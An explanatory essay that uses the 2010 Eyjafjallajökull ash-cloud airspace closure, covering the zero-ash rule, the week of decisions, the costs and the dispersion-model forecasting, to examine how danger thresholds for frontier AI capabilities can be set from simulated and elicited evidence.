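# Setting AI danger thresholds when the evidence comes from models and simulations: lessons from the 2010 ash cloud

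## What is a danger threshold, and what counts as evidence that it has been crossed?

A danger threshold is a level of some measured or estimated quantity at which a set response begins, such as closing an airspace or restricting a product. In April 2010, European authorities closed airspace after a computer forecast showed ash from Eyjafjallajökull, an erupting volcano in Iceland, drifting over much of the continent. The rule then in force set the threshold at any ash at all. The closures effectively shut down flying in Europe for a week, stranded thousands of passengers and cost airlines at least $1 billion, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2010). Three months later, AIN reported, engineers were still struggling to understand precisely how ash damages an aircraft.

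In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of its capabilities, above all at hacking. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" and limited access to a small set of partners doing defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Still, Anthropic judged from tests that wide access would be dangerous, and it restricted the model without waiting for an attack.

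### The three parts of a threshold

Every danger threshold combines an estimate of how much of the hazard is present, a tolerance limit (how much of the hazard can be present before the harm becomes unacceptable) and a response. A bridge's weight limit is an easy case, because a scale gives the weight of the lorry, engineers have calculated what the bridge can carry, and the police turn away lorries that are too heavy. The posted limit is deliberately set well below the load that would bring the bridge down, to leave a safety margin. Ash and AI are harder cases, because estimates of the hazard are unreliable and nobody is sure what the tolerance limit should be.

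In 2010 the estimate of where the ash was and how much was in the air came largely from a dispersion model, a computer model that calculates how wind and gravity spread and remove airborne material. The tolerance limit was less well established. Until that year the industry had only a poor quantitative understanding of how much ash an engine could stand, according to *Ash deposition and what damage this can cause the engine* (2016), by the Rolls-Royce engineer Rory Clarkson. Specialists from 28 countries had already met in Seattle in 1991 to discuss ash and aircraft. In his introduction to the proceedings, Thomas Casadevall of the US Geological Survey listed the minimum concentration that damages an engine among the things still to be determined.

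Without a number for how much ash was safe, regulators defaulted to zero. As Casadevall put it, complete avoidance is the only procedure that guarantees flight safety. That is hard to fault as engineering, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the estimate, because regulators must close the same airspace whether the forecast shows a trace of ash or a thick cloud.

AI has both gaps too. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that the limits of current testing make it hard to tell whether a model has reached a given level of capability. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, which is the tolerance problem. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, contrasts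 this with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk and developers must show that they meet it. That seems right in general, but by 2010 aviation still had no worked-out figure for volcanic ash, although it had known for nearly thirty years that ash could stop all four engines of a jumbo jet.

How to respond is a separate choice, and people who share a worry can choose differently. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it labels "Critical". It still released the model broadly, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections, but planned to start with a group of testers for the most advanced security work. Anthropic had restricted its whole model to a limited group. Neither company could have determined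 from its test results which of these approaches to take.

### What ash does to a jet engine

Volcanic ash is pulverised rock, crystal and glass. A jet engine's compressor squeezes incoming air, its combustor burns fuel in that air, and the hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor. Ash does different damage at each stage.

In the compressor the particles are an abrasive. They wear down the blades, which costs efficiency and also reduces the engine's surge margin, its reserve against a sudden reversal of the airflow. Then the ash reaches the combustor and some of it melts. Clarkson gives gas temperatures of roughly 1,250 to 1,600 °C in the hot section, while ash begins to stick to surfaces at anything from below 1,000 to about 1,300 °C. (The sands and dusts that engineers normally use in tests need 1,350 °C or more, so long experience of flying in deserts is a shaky guide to ash,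 although US Air Force studies have found some natural dusts that melt in the same range as ash.)

The nozzle guide vanes, a ring of fixed blades just behind the combustor, steer gas into the turbine. The vanes are cooled, so molten ash that touches them solidifies into glass. A photograph in USGS's *Ash deposits inside the jet engine that encountered the ash cloud* shows dark glassy crusts along their leading edges. The gaps between the vanes control how much gas can pass through the engine. As the gaps narrow, the compressor has to push against increasing resistance until it can no longer keep the gas moving forward. The flow then reverses, the flame often goes out, and the engine stops producing thrust.

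The industry learned most of this from two flights. In 1982 British Airways Flight 9, a Boeing 747, flew at night into ash from Galunggung, a volcano in Indonesia. All four engines lost power, and the aircraft descended from 37,000 feet to about 13,500 before the crew could restart engines. They then landed at Jakarta. The pilots could not see the ash, their instruments could not detect it, and nobody had warned them. Casadevall's *First International Symposium on Volcanic Ash and Aviation Safety* (1991) records that a second 747 lost all its engines over the same volcano within three weeks.

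KLM Flight 867 was descending towards Anchorage on 15 December 1989 with 245 people aboard when it entered what turned out to be an ash cloud, some 150 nautical miles from Redoubt, an erupting volcano southwest of the city. The crew applied full power to climb out. About a minute later all four engines failed, and they restarted only after eight or nine attempts, at 13,300 feet, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Repairs cost more than $80 million. Climbing was instinctive but probably made things worse, because higher thrust makes the engine hotter and draws more ash through it. Boeing had already advised pilots caught in ash to cut thrust to idle, but KLM had no procedure for such an encounter.

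So an engine's tolerance for ash is not a single fixed number. It varies with the thrust setting, the engine's design and the chemistry of the ash. It also varies with time. Clarkson and Simpson, in *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, conclude that concentration and length of exposure matter most, and they multiply the two to get a dose:

dose = concentration × time of exposure

An hour at 2 milligrams per cubic metre gives the same dose as one minute at 120. But dose only approximates harm. Clarkson reports that a given mass of ash tends to leave more deposit on the vanes when it arrives faster.

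Setting a threshold also requires deciding which harms count. Neal and Guffanti (2010) explain in *Airborne Volcanic Ash* that high concentrations of ash can make engines fail, while low concentrations wear parts out early. A limit that prevents crashes may still leave an airline with ruinous repair bills, and engine research cannot settle whether a regulator should take those bills into account.

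### Frontier models and the dangers testers look for

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The same model may write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. Developers train it on enormous amounts of data rather than specifying its abilities one by one, so they have to test it to find out what it can do, including for someone who means harm.

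Most danger testing concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lack of skill has limited how many people can do serious damage with either, and a capable model might supply that skill. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Fortune (2026) described the worry that models like Mythos may let people with less technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks, without the careful prompting and well-designed tooling that such attacks otherwise require.

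Biological weapons could do more harm because a disease can spread far beyond the people its maker could reach directly. It is also much harder to test whether a model can help someone make one. Testers can let a model attack a practice network, but they won't build a pathogen to check whether its instructions work. Instead, they use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

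Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are danger thresholds that state what a model can do. At OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, a suitably equipped model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human direction, even where many of the targets are well defended. That description doesn't include how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A risk threshold states a likelihood and a severity, such as a one in a thousand chance per year of an attack that kills a hundred people (an invented figure). Estimating risk from capability requires knowing who will have access to the model, how many of them want to attack something, how good the defences are, and how well the safeguards around the model (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) work.

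Schuett and colleagues include adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, but note that others use the term for capabilities alone. The narrower use is clearer because it separates the hazard from the response to it. An ash limit in milligrams per cubic metre is similarly narrow. Forecasters can estimate the concentration of ash, leaving others to calculate the probability of engine failure.

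### Observed, simulated and elicited evidence

Observed evidence consists of measurements or incidents from the real setting in which the harm would occur. For ash, it comes from aircraft that have flown into it. *Ash vs. airplanes* (Morton, 2017) counts 129 reported encounters between 1953 and 2009. Seventy-nine caused some damage and nine involved some degree of engine shutdown in flight, but every aircraft landed safely. The AI equivalent would be the record of a real break-in that criminals carried out with a model's help.

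Observed evidence often doesn't settle the matter, because investigators can see the damage without knowing the dose. Clarkson and Simpson had about 239 known encounters to draw on, but both the concentration and the duration could be estimated for very few of them. Their chart of exposures has only 15 points for volcanic ash, some of them from engine tests. Researchers who did estimate the concentration sometimes got it from a model. At the 1991 symposium, William Rose and Alexander Kostinski used eruption rates and dispersion models to estimate the ash concentration in clouds that aircraft had met. When the concentration is calculated this way, errors in estimating the hazard can carry over into the tolerance limit.

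Simulated evidence comes from a computer model or from an artificial environment that stands in for the real one. Examples include the ash forecast of April 2010 and results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers see whether a person or an AI can carry out an attack from start to finish. Simulated evidence can mislead when the builders leave out something that matters in the real world. For example, a range without staff watching for intruders is easier to attack than a company that has them.

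Elicited evidence is what an AI model does when testers try to draw out its best or most dangerous performance. They rewrite the instructions, supply hacking tools, allow many attempts, and perhaps use a version that doesn't refuse. A success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to draw it out. Testers often run these tests inside a cyber range, so the results are both elicited and simulated evidence.

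Ash has no exact counterpart, because an engine has no hidden abilities to draw out. The closest equivalent is deliberately feeding ash into an engine, as NASA and the US Air Force did in the summer of 2015. They used an engine of a C-17 transport aircraft and 7,000-year-old ash from Mount Mazama, and ran the engine for about seven hours at roughly 1 milligram per cubic metre, then for nearly seven more at 10. Clarkson reports that after the first three hours at the higher level, the exhaust was about 5 °C hotter, the compressor had eroded and there was a significant deposit on the guide vanes. The engineers knew the dose, which they usually don't, but they tested only one type of engine and one type of ash.

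### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm is a response to a hazard that would not have done the harm people feared. A missed danger is harm that occurs when the response was absent or too weak. KLM 867 was a missed danger caused by a wrong estimate of where the ash was. Controllers had steered the flight away from the ash's last known position. But according to the NTSB, forecasters expected the cloud to move at 60 knots, and satellite data later showed it moving at about 120. Even the strictest tolerance limit would not have helped the crew, because their chart showed the cloud in the wrong place.

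Alaskan forecasters in the same eruptions also faced the opposite problem. They lacked data on particle size, concentration and the winds near the volcano, so to be safe they drew wide hazard zones around the predicted track, and aircraft could lose time flying around air that was mostly clear. Lowering a tolerance limit means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both.

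False alarms are hard to identify because they leave little evidence. Investigators could take apart KLM 867's engines after it landed and find turbine damage in all four, but inspecting an aircraft that never took off can't show whether the flight would have been safe. Likewise, if a company withholds a model and no attacks follow, the model may have been harmless or withholding it may have prevented them. Six months after the airspace closure, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010) proposed that regulators gather the missing evidence for ash by continuing to fly test aircraft through eruptions around the world, measuring the ash as well as the technology allowed, and inspecting the engines afterwards.

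## Why did Europe close its airspace in April 2010, and who decided?

Each European country decided separately to close its own airspace. The closures came over several days and together shut airspace across Europe because the national authorities were applying the same international rule to much the same forecast. The rule did not let them weigh false alarms against missed dangers, but it had caused little trouble for decades because ash had rarely drifted into busy airspace.

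### The rule, and the clean air it depended on

The rule came from guidance by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation: "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid". *A history of ash and aviation*, by Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, explains that volcanoes erupt often but mostly where there is little air traffic. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres around the world track the ash, and airlines fly around it. A detour takes some extra time and fuel, so there was little reason to ask whether the ash was thick enough to matter.

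Avoiding ash depends on having clean air to detour through. In April 2010 a settled weather pattern spread the ash across some of the most congested airspace in the world, and there was no way round. ICAO's guidance gave no other option, as the CAA pointed out in a briefing of 14 May 2010, which Stephen (2016), one of its information officers, later released. The CAA also conceded there that zero tolerance was "not based on hard scientific evidence".

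Pilots and airspace managers also followed different versions of the rule. According to *Heeding Eyjafjallajökull's lessons* (Theil, 2013), pilots and flight planners had for some time tried to avoid *visible* ash, while airspace managers tried to avoid *all* ash. Theil, a former ICAO regional director, points out that pilots can't see ash at night, and that avoiding all ash closes airspace that poses no significant risk. In April 2010 the airspace managers made the decision, so the stricter version applied.

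### Who did what

The London Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre, part of Britain's weather service, the Met Office, forecast where the ash would go. After Iceland's meteorologists reported the eruption, the centre ran its dispersion model and began issuing advisories, but it had no power to close airspace.

In Britain, the power to close airspace lay in practice with NATS, the company that runs air traffic control. Airliners fly under instrument flight rules, so they need a controller's clearance to enter controlled airspace. The British closure began when NATS stopped giving these clearances, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then reinforced it with an official notice to pilots.

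Engine makers could have supplied the missing tolerance limit but hadn't. The *COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, a record of volcanologists' discussions after the crisis, says scientists had been asking airlines and manufacturers for a numerical limit for years, most recently at a meeting in Paris in 2008 and a workshop in Chile in March 2010, weeks before the closure. A manufacturer that named a figure would have had to defend it with very little data, and as long as detours were cheap there was presumably little pressure to try.

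Each state decided whether to open or close its own airspace. The EU's transport ministers collectively, and Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic and then had 38 member states, could only recommend a common approach for states to carry out. On 21 April, IATA (2010), the airlines' trade association, complained that states were applying the new plan unevenly and called this an embarrassment for Europe. The Netherlands had let some flights resume on the evening of Monday 19 April, while Germany didn't fully reopen until the morning of Wednesday 21 April.

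### Why controllers acted on a forecast

NATS describes its remit as not directing flights into a "known flight hazard". FlightGlobal, the aviation news service, judged that an air traffic provider that did so would be in a "morally and legally parlous" position, but asked whether the ash over Europe was a known hazard or a suspected one. Weather satellites could detect the core of the plume downwind of the volcano but not the thin, widely dispersed ash that covered most of the continent. For that, the authorities relied on computer modelling and a limited number of air samples.

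A controller enforcing a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre needs to know how much ash is in the air, but under a limit of zero it's enough to know that some is there. By the end of the first day, there was good evidence of ash in several places. Six ground-based lidars, which detect airborne particles with lasers, had found ash over Britain. Five Finnish air force F-18s had flown that Thursday from a base north of Helsinki, and inspectors afterwards found what looked like severe ash damage in some of their engines.

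To justify the closure, the forecast only had to be right about where there was any ash, which is much easier than predicting how much there was. A controller might well have suspected that the ash over southern England was too thin to be dangerous, but there was no agreed safe concentration to compare it with.

Liability probably also encouraged controllers to keep aircraft out of the forecast ash cloud. If a controller cleared an aircraft into it despite a written warning and the engines failed, it would be hard to argue that the hazard was only suspected. Cancelled flights were expensive, but nobody was likely to blame an individual controller for following ICAO's guidance.

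### From 14 to 18 April

Eyjafjallajökull had been erupting since 20 March, but the explosive phase began on Wednesday 14 April. By evening the plume was about 10 kilometres high, and north-westerly winds were carrying it towards Europe. A British crisis group first met that night, with members from the CAA, NATS, the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Transport. It later met up to three times a day.

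Early on Thursday the ash reached Scottish airspace. In Britain, NATS announced that it would not clear flights into contaminated airspace from midday until at least 6 p.m. Other countries followed as the ash reached them, and the closure became the largest in Europe since the Second World War. European traffic that Thursday was 27% lower than a week earlier.

On Friday, the second day of the closure, a gap in the ash let Manchester airport open briefly. The eruption then intensified, sending ash up to 30,000 feet. By now the CAA could see that the disruption would not end quickly. It couldn't end the closure without a limit for how much ash aircraft could tolerate, so it began to assemble almost 100 organisations to consider whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash than the existing guidance allowed.

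The CAA chaired the first of four international teleconferences on Saturday. The participants were engine and airframe makers, airlines, safety regulators, meteorologists and geologists. The weather was not expected to clear the ash. An operator in Penzance, in the far southwest of England, found ash on an aircraft after it landed, and the military reported the same from west Wales and northern England.

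On Sunday the engine makers asked for more data on likely ash levels before they would agree to a new limit. How much ash an engine can stand doesn't depend on how much is in the sky, but it is much easier to accept a particular low level once somebody has measured it than to say in general where danger begins. The CAA therefore had a research aircraft, a Dornier 228, fly ahead of a British Airways jet to measure the ash that the jet would meet. Airlines were also running their own test flights, and drew much stronger conclusions from them. About 5,000 flights operated in Europe that Sunday, compared with about 25,000 a week earlier.

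### A plan on Monday, a number on Tuesday

Three separate meetings took place on Monday 19 April. In the morning Eurocontrol announced a plan to reopen airspace in stages. Siim Kallas, the European transport commissioner, said the authorities of all 38 member states had recommended it, FlightGlobal reported. The EU's transport ministers endorsed the plan by videoconference that afternoon. The CAA also held its third technical teleconference that day, but the engine makers still could not agree on a limit.

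The plan divided the sky into three zones:

- Around the densest ash, all flights would remain banned.
- Where there was some ash but less of it, flights could in principle resume, and national authorities would decide on operations in coordination with each other.
- Where there was no ash, there would be no restrictions.

The Council of the European Union's *Communication of the Extraordinary Council of Transport* (2010) describes the first zone as the "central nucleus of the emissions" but gives no concentration at which it ends. The CAA's timeline adds a buffer of 60 nautical miles around the area of higher density, also without a figure for that density. According to Eurocontrol's statement in CAPA's *EUROCONTROL* (2010), the states concerned would draw the no-fly zone from the London centre's forecasts, and Eurocontrol would send them new data every six hours.

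The ministers' agreement accepted for the first time that passengers could fly through some ash. But it set no tolerance limit, so nobody could say, except by judgement, where the first zone ended and the second began. On Monday Britain opened its airspace to aircraft overflying above 20,000 feet, on the grounds that they would be above the ash, but it waited for the engine makers before allowing any aircraft to land.

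The new zones took effect on Tuesday morning. A fourth teleconference followed, and by the afternoon the key manufacturers had agreed to a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. The CAA's board held an emergency meeting at 17:30 and adopted the limit. The CAA then briefed the transport secretary and the airlines, and announced that British airspace would reopen at 22:00. Nine engine makers publicly supported the limit. Airlines had to assess the risks of their own operations, inspect each aircraft for ash damage before and after every flight, and report any encounter with ash.

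According to the briefing that Stephen released, crews on three of the first flights into Heathrow reported smelling sulphur, a sign that ash was still in the air and that they had passed through or near it. Airlines spent Wednesday 21 April getting aircraft and crews back into position, and on Thursday more than 27,000 flights operated, close to the normal number.

Kallas argued that the decision had not been unreasonably delayed. Alex Bristol, a general manager at NATS, told FlightGlobal that in a perfect world it might have come roughly a day earlier, but that nobody could have skipped the work of settling on an acceptable risk. That seems fair for the week itself, but most of the four days of teleconferences went on a question that scientists had put to the industry in 2008.

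When ash returned in early May, the forecasts still showed it over a wide area, but under the new limit the authorities closed only the airspace where it was densest. Ash exceeded 2 milligrams in parts of British airspace, and airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland. On 4 May Kallas told reporters that under the method of 14 April, Europe could have closed "a very large part" of its airspace again, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Volcanic ash aftermath*.

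### What the closure cost

Counts of cancelled flights are similar, although they cover different periods. IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) gives more than 100,000 over seven days, with about 19,000 a day at the peak on 18 and 19 April. Eurocontrol's statisticians, as summarised by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, also put the number at more than 100,000, but for the eight days to 22 April. The Irish Aviation Authority (2015) gives a total of 104,000 over nearly four weeks. This total is close to the others because airlines cancelled few flights after the first week. Oxford Economics (2010), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash*, counted only another 5,000 or so up to 24 May.

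The passenger figures differ more. Oxford Economics estimated that seven million people were affected, while the European Commission and Eurocontrol both put the figure at ten million. IATA put the number of scheduled passengers affected on the Monday, one of the two worst days along with Sunday, at about 1.25 million. Seven days at that rate would make 8.7 million, and the closures were less extensive on most days, so the ten million probably includes more than individual scheduled passengers. Eurocontrol's figure counts passenger journeys, so somebody who lost both legs of a return trip would count twice.

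The most commonly cited estimate of airlines' lost revenue is IATA's $1.7 billion, which British sources give as £1.1 billion. IATA first estimated the loss at $200 million a day, then doubled that as the closures spread. Airlines saved up to $110 million a day on fuel, and some passengers rebooked, but airlines also had to pay for stranded passengers' hotels and meals, which cost the members of one European association nearly €200 million. Nobody seems to have calculated the net loss.

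Oxford Economics, working for Airbus, estimated that the aviation sector lost $2.6 billion, or $2.2 billion after allowing for postponed trips. This is higher than IATA's figure mainly because it includes airports, service companies and governments' lost tax revenue. Oxford Economics also estimated the loss to world GDP at $4.7 billion in the first week and $5.0 billion by 24 May. These totals overlap, so adding them would count much of the damage twice.

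Europe suffered the largest loss, but the Middle East and Africa lost more relative to the size of their economies, at 1.8% of a week's GDP compared with 0.7% in Europe. Kenyan exporters of flowers and vegetables, who had no part in any of the teleconferences, reported losses of $3 million a day and temporarily laid off thousands of workers.

### Had anyone prepared?

The eruption did not surprise volcanologists. Theil notes that scientists had detected magma moving under Eyjafjallajökull as early as 1992–94 and deep earthquakes in 1999–2000. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, said much the same of her colleagues in evidence to MPs, which a member quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011).

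The British government had nonetheless stopped planning for it. Each year the Cabinet Office drew up a National Risk Assessment, an unpublished list of emergencies the country should be ready for. UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) summarises a March 2011 report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which found that officials had dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation from the process in 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists. The committee thought the government used science well enough once an emergency had begun, but objected that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser had little connection with the risk assessment. It recommended that nobody sign off the assessment until the adviser was satisfied with the science, and that a new independent scientific committee review it. The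 Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* quotes the MPs' fear that ministers saw scientific advice as "something to reach for once an emergency happens".

The committee also held that the government would "undoubtedly" have coped better had it listened, though how much better is less clear. Contingency plans for ash had been in place for Europe and the North Atlantic since 2004. Under those plans, controllers were to keep flights out of contaminated airspace, so following them correctly produced the closure. An entry in a British risk assessment would not have changed ICAO's guidance or obliged an American engine maker to name a limit. But it might have led an official to ask in 2009 what would happen if ash covered Heathrow, and to learn that the answer depended on an engine limit that nobody had established.

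Lord Adonis, the transport secretary during the crisis, told the committee that why Britain was unprepared was a question for the CAA to answer, according to SASIG (2010), a local-government aviation group. The government later accepted that its chief scientific adviser should have a more formal role in the risk assessment. Volcanic ash is now on the national risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption* entry describes an eruption lasting three months, with up to 15 days of severe disruption to flights.

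## How does a computer model turn an eruption into an ash concentration?

The Met Office uses the height of a volcano's plume to estimate how much ash it is emitting, and assumes that a small share of that ash is fine enough to travel far. Its dispersion model, NAME, then calculates where the wind carries the fine ash and how thinly it spreads. NAME gives the average ash concentration in a large box of air, and in 2010 the forecasters multiplied that average to allow for denser patches inside the box.

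For the first days of the closure, Met Office forecasters did not forecast concentrations. They released a nominal amount of ash in the model and used a table from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, to decide how dilute the ash had to become before they left it off the map. Around 19 April, the Met Office agreed with the aviation authorities to forecast peak concentrations, according to *Operational prediction of ash concentrations in the distal volcanic cloud* (Webster, Thomson and colleagues, 2012). Research staff wrote the new code and ran it in shifts from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m., using separate computers because they could not make the changes within the normal operational system, according to the slides in the Met Office's *The Eyjafjallajökull eruption*.

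Webster and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the edge of the cloud on the earlier maps lay at roughly 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre. The zero-ash rule had therefore always relied on a threshold above zero, because a dispersion model spreads ash into ever smaller traces and somebody has to decide where to stop drawing the cloud. NOAA had designed its table to show where ash would be visible, which is not directly related to how much ash an engine can tolerate.

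### From plume height to emission rate

Nobody can directly measure how fast ash leaves a volcano, but the plume's height gives a rough idea because more powerful eruptions generally send their plumes higher. In 2010 the heights came mainly from a weather radar at Keflavík airport in Iceland. The radar scans at a few fixed angles, which alone gives an error of one or two kilometres, and cloud or mountains sometimes hid the plume.

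Mastin, Guffanti and colleagues (2009), in *A multidisciplinary effort to assign realistic source parameters to models*, collected a few dozen eruptions for which volcanologists knew both the height and the rate, and fitted a curve:

H = 2.00 × V^0.241

Here H is the height of the plume above the vent in kilometres, and V is the volume of magma erupted each second in cubic metres, counted as solid rock without gas bubbles. A forecaster has the height and wants the rate, so the formula has to be turned round:

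V = (H ÷ 2.00)^(1 ÷ 0.241), or about (H ÷ 2.00)^4.15

The 10-kilometre plume of 14 April rose about 8.3 kilometres above the vent, and for that height the formula gives about 370 cubic metres of magma per second. At the density Mastin and colleagues assume, 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, that is about 930 tonnes per second.

Raising the height to the power of 4.15 magnifies any error in it. If the forecaster's height is 20% too high, the calculated emission rate is about 2.1 times the true rate (1.2^4.15). If it is 20% too low, the forecast contains only about 40% of the ash.

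An error in plume height changes the estimated mass more when the plume is low. The Met Office warns in its slides that an error of one kilometre either way changes the mass tenfold, but for the tall plume of 14 April the formula gives between about 550 and 1,490 tonnes per second, a range of less than threefold. The range is tenfold for a plume 3.7 kilometres above the vent, and wider for anything lower. Eyjafjallajökull was often that weak. Met Office (2010) reported on 20 April that debris was rising to 4 or 5 kilometres for much of the day.

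Even a perfect height measurement would leave a lot of uncertainty, because eruptions don't follow the curve closely. Mastin and colleagues expect only about half of eruptions to have a rate within a factor of four, in either direction, of the one the curve gives. Their list includes two plumes about 10 kilometres high, one from Izu-Oshima in Japan in 1986, with a rate of 800 tonnes per second, and one from Mount St Helens in June 1980, with a rate of 20,000. Wind and moisture affect how high a plume rises, but Mastin and colleagues could not clearly trace the scatter to any one cause.

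### The share of ash that travels

Most of what a volcano throws out lands nearby, because large grains fall quickly and small ones stick together and fall too. NAME doesn't calculate this fallout, so the Met Office multiplies the emission rate by the fraction of material it expects to stay airborne after this fallout, and releases only that much in the model. The Met Office uses 5%. Published estimates, from earlier eruptions and this one, range from about 0.05% to 10%.

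If the shape of the source stays the same, the forecast concentration is proportional to the emission rate multiplied by this fraction, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the reported height is 20% too high and the true fraction is 1%. The height error inflates the forecast by a factor of 2.1 and the fraction error by a factor of 5, so the forecast is about 11 times too high, even if the volcano fits the curve exactly. If the true fraction were 0.05%, the forecast would be about 210 times too high. The errors can also cancel by chance. If the height is 20% too high and the true fraction is 10%, the forecast is almost right.

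The 5% default is near the top of the published range, so it can make a forecast up to 100 times too high but only two times too low. It therefore errs towards false alarms. It seems to have been about right for Eyjafjallajökull, because Helen Dacre, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, found that forecasts matched measurements reasonably well with a fraction of about 2–6%.

### Moving the ash through the weather

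Scientists first developed NAME to predict the spread of radioactive material after the Chernobyl accident. It releases large numbers of model particles, each of which represents many real grains of ash. In 2010 the Met Office spread the release evenly from the vent to the top of the plume. Real plumes usually have more of their ash near the top, but an even release makes the forecast less likely to show clean air where there is ash.

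NAME then moves the particles in short time steps, using winds from the Met Office's weather model. That model had a grid of about 25 kilometres in 2010, too coarse to show small eddies, so NAME also gives each particle a random push to represent turbulence.

Meanwhile the particles sink at a speed that depends on their size. A grain 100 micrometres across (a tenth of a millimetre) falls at about 0.55 metres per second, so it takes about five hours to fall 10 kilometres. A 10-micrometre grain falls about 80 times more slowly, so under gravity alone it could stay up for more than two weeks. Rain removes ash much faster. Where the weather model has rain, NAME removes ash inside the cloud, where droplets capture it, and below the cloud, where falling drops sweep it up. Ash that reaches the ground stays there. To save computing time, the Met Office also deleted ash from the model when it was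 more than six days old. In six days, a wind of 10 metres per second would carry ash about 5,000 kilometres.

The model's grain sizes came from flights through the ash of other volcanoes, including Redoubt, and most of the mass was in grains of 10 to 30 micrometres. When British scientists sampled the real cloud, they found most of the mass in grains of 1 to 10 micrometres, with a peak around 3 to 5 (Johnson, Turnbull and colleagues, 2012, *In situ observations of volcanic ash clouds from the FAAM aircraft*). So the model's ash was sinking too fast. Sinking speed affects where the ash goes as well as how long it stays in the air, because winds differ with height. Johnson and colleagues note that using smaller particles sometimes improved the forecast position of the cloud.

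### From particles to milligrams

NAME calculates concentration by adding up the ash in a box of air and dividing by the box's volume. In 2010 the boxes were about 40 kilometres square and, in the lowest layer, 20,000 feet deep, and the Met Office averaged the result over six hours. A box in that layer holds nearly 10,000 cubic kilometres of air, so a thousand tonnes of fine ash spread evenly through it gives a concentration of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre. The volcano emitted that much fine ash in about 20 seconds on 14 April, given the rate calculated above and a fine-ash fraction of 5%.

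But ash doesn't spread evenly. Lidars at Exeter and Cardington in England showed a layer 200 to 300 metres thick on 15–16 April, while the layer in NAME was about 1,500 metres thick, even with results in 100-metre slices. This difference alone would make the modelled peak concentration five to eight times too low. The forecasters therefore multiplied the average by 20 to estimate the highest concentration an aircraft might meet somewhere in the box. The thousand tonnes would then appear on the chart as 2 milligrams per cubic metre, which was the new limit for engines.

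Met Office scientists got the figure of 20 by comparing the first measurements with the model around 17–19 April, not from a theory of how ash clouds form layers. The measured peaks were about as high as the model's averages would have been if all the erupted material had been fine ash. Multiplying by 5% and then by 20 leaves the result unchanged, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that only the product of the two numbers affects the forecast. The Met Office didn't need to know either number because the measurements had fixed their product, at least for this volcano in that week. This is the main reason a fraction that might have been wrong by a factor of 100 did not ruin the forecasts.

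After the eruption, the Met Office calculated averages in layers 2,500 feet deep, which show more of the structure, and cut the multiplier to 10. It later dropped the multiplier altogether because it had no reason to expect the same value to suit the next volcano. As a result, 2 milligrams on a chart from May 2010 isn't quite equivalent to 2 milligrams on a chart today. When forecasters change their method, they in effect change the regulator's limit, even if the number stays the same.

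### What aircraft and lidars found

Measured concentrations also depend on calculation. Britain's research aircraft, a BAe-146, carried an instrument under its wing that shone a laser on passing particles and sized each one by the light it scattered. Johnson and colleagues had to assume the particles' shape, density and optical properties to convert these sizes into a mass. Scientists think most of the results are within a factor of two of the true value, which is much more accurate than the forecasts.

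The BAe-146 made 12 flights on nine days between 20 April and 18 May. On the first two days it had to stay out of the ash and measure it from above with a lidar. From 22 April it could fly through ash wherever the forecast concentration was below 2 milligrams per cubic metre. Peaks in the ash clouds were typically between 0.2 and 2 milligrams. The highest reading, over Scotland on 14 May, was somewhere between 2 and 5 milligrams, but ice crystals may have inflated it.

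A German research aircraft, the Falcon, flew 17 times between 19 April and 18 May and passed through ash 34 times. Schumann, Weinzierl and colleagues (2011), in *Airborne observations of the Eyjafjalla volcano ash cloud over Europe*, report that the concentration it encountered was always below 1 milligram of ash per cubic metre. The ash layers were typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide and from a few hundred metres to 3 kilometres deep.

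Webster and colleagues collected 168 measurements of peak concentration from aircraft, ground lidars and a balloon, and compared each with NAME's figure for the same place, height and time. They re-ran the model with weather data compiled after the event, which made this a somewhat easier test than checking the forecasts the Met Office had issued. With the method in use at the end of the eruption, 24% of the model's peaks were within a factor of two of the measured ones, 25% were more than double and 51% were less than half. Almost all were within a factor of about 30.

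On this evidence the model more often showed too little ash than too much. But the sample is lopsided. The British crew avoided areas where the forecast was above 2 milligrams, so if NAME had badly exaggerated the densest ash, their flights would mostly have missed it. Coverage of the first days is also thin. Only three of the 168 measurements date from before 19 April, all of them from the ground in southern England, so they can say very little about the concentrations over the rest of Europe when the closure began. (The airlines' own test flights that weekend are a separate matter, because they mainly inspected engines.)

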